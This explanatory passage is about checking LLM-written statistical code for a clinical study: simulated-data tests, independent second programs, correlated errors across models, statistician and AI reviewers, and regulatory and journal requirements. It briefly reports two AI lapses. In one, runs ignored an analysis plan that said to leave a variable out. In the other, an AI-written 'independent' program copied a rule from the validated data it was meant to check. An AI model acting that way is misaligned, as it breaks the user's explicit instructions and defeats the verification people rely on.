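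The simulated data must also contain whatever triggers the error:

| Simulated patients | True risk ratio | Ratio after the faulty merge |
|---|---|---|
| The drug halves the risk, and failed kidneys have more biopsies | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| The drug halves the risk, and everyone has one biopsy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The drug has no effect, and failed kidneys have more biopsies | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The risk ratio reveals the error only in the first version. Even there, the user would miss it if the script reported only an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of losing the kidney (the number of patients who lost it divided by the number who kept it). The merge triples the odds in both groups, so their ratio stays at the correct value of 0.44. It is therefore safer to compare the percentages for each group as well.

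The doctor can check the invented patients in a spreadsheet before using them, by counting how many in each group lost the kidney. Making them realistic is harder. In this example, the invented patients get the drug at random, but real doctors might give it to patients who are already doing badly. A script that does not account for this would pass the test and still give a misleading answer on the clinic's data.

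Some tools now run such checks automatically. *AI4BayesCode* (2026) describes a system that writes samplers, which are programs that estimate the unknown quantities in a statistical model by drawing many random values. The system compiles each program, runs more than twenty checks for common mistakes, and then tests the program on simulated data. If the program fails at any stage, an LLM revises it, up to a set number of attempts. Because the simulated data follow the user's chosen model, testing on them can reveal a faulty program but not an unsuitable model.

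### A second program for the same analysis

In clinical trials, a second programmer often writes the analysis again from the same written specification, without seeing the first program, and the team compares the results. This can catch a slip by either programmer or reveal that the specification is ambiguous. It misses errors in the specification and any mistake that both programmers make.

*Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2017 survey of British clinical trials units. Of the 31 units that responded, 24 used independent programming, mostly for a trial's main outcome.

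Yan and Zhang, who work at the drug company Merck, tested whether an LLM could write the second program. They give a separate copy of Claude only the specification and the source data, not the first program. Claude first sets out how it will calculate each variable and lists anything unclear. A person reviews this plan before Claude writes the code.

They tried it on five datasets from a trial with 254 patients. On average, 97.1% to 100% of the values matched the validated versions, depending on the dataset. The work took about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes of human review. People familiar with the data estimated that doing it by hand would take three to five programmer-days.

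In one case, the specification didn't define how small a hospital had to be for its patients to be grouped with those from other small hospitals. The program was not independent, because it derived this rule from the validated data it was supposed to reproduce. An automatic code check caught the problem.

Yan and Zhang warn that two copies of one model will tend to misinterpret a specification in the same way. They compared Claude's output with validated data, not with another AI-written program, so their match rates don't measure how often two AI-written programs would make the same mistake.

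In Wu and colleagues' eye-disease study, seven of the nine runs that started from only the clinical aims dropped the same 184 eyes. A researcher who compared two of these nine runs at random would have a 58% chance of finding the same wrong number in both (21 of 36 possible pairs) and a 39% chance of finding that they disagreed. A detailed analysis plan fixed this error in nearly all runs, but they then shared a new one, which was to include the number of injections in the statistical model even though the plan said to leave it out and explained why.

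Using different models helps less than we might expect. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had five agent systems with various models write the same missile-defense program in three languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed a preliminary test on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. The specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

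When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The doctor could give the same written description to another company's model and compare the results. If they differ, at least one is wrong or the description is unclear. If they agree, that is some evidence that the code is right, though weaker evidence than it seems.

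### Review by a statistician

A statistician can question the method as well as the code, for example by asking whether patients who died with a working kidney should count as losses. Wu and colleagues recommend that an expert check the variables in the statistical model, the cutoffs for including patients, and how the code calculates the concordance score. They warn that checking code line by line takes a lot of time.

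In an experiment on checking published social science research, teams found more major errors without AI help. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published results and find coding errors. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT do most of the work. According to *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, which describes the same experiment, teams without AI found on average 0.7 more major errors than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams.

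These figures don't show how many errors the teams missed, so they are not catch rates. AI can probably do better than the ChatGPT-led teams did, as the researchers point out. But the result is a reason not to assume that a statistician who reviews code with an AI assistant will find more errors than one who works without it.

If no statistician is available, the doctor can at least ask the LLM to test the assumptions behind its method. In Wu and colleagues' original runs, the agent never did this unprompted. When the researchers explicitly asked for these tests, it did them in 17 of 18 runs. The doctor still has to know to ask, and may need help interpreting the results.

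### Review by another AI

AI reviewers can be very good at finding errors in small, clearly described programs. Sabry had LLMs judge programs from benchmarks such as Mostly Basic Programming Problems. The LLMs wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix the problem. Sabry estimates that for 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, the longer review would produce 9.2 working fixes. When reviewers correctly rejected a program, 93.1% of their fixes worked, which implies that they caught about 99% of the faulty programs.

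Even so, the reviewers would reject about 5 correct programs among those 100, along with about 10 faulty ones. If only one program in 100 were faulty, they would still reject about 6 correct ones, so most of their rejections would be false alarms. A doctor who can't read the code can't easily tell which alarms are real, and accepting every fix is risky because some of the reviewers' edits broke correct programs.

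The near-perfect catch rate probably won't carry over to the doctor's script. A benchmark exercise specifies exactly what the program should do, but the doctor's request may leave open which patients to include, and an AI reviewer can't check the script against a rule that nobody wrote down.

AI can also review the finished paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and found that most of the 12 AI systems it tested raised false alarms in fewer than 10% of cases. But a reviewer who sees only the paper often can't tell that the code dropped 40 patients.

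### What regulators and journals require

The 2012 clinical trials guide from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, lists methods the agency accepts for checking statistical programs. The list, which Gamble and colleagues reproduce, includes writing a second program, comparing the output with the raw data while also reviewing the code, and reusing code that has already passed such checks. How much checking a program needs depends on its complexity and on the consequences of an error. The guide predates AI-written code, and because it covers clinical trials, it wouldn't apply to the kidney doctor's study of existing records.

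The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug companies to validate their trial datasets and results but does not prescribe a method, according to Gupta and Sabat Stofsel (2025). Yan and Zhang also write that FDA guidance doesn't require a second program to check the first. Both pairs promote alternatives to traditional double programming, and Sabat Stofsel runs a software company, Verisian. A company that wants to drop the second program should therefore read the guidance itself.

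Medical journals' AI policies focus more on disclosure. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) reports that by 2024 more than 80% of publishers' policies required authors to disclose any use of AI in preparing a manuscript. Some journals also ask for the full prompts and interaction logs, which could show a reader what the authors asked for and perhaps how they responded to errors. A disclosure alone can leave it unclear what checking was done, as it did in the kidney study from Diyarbakır.
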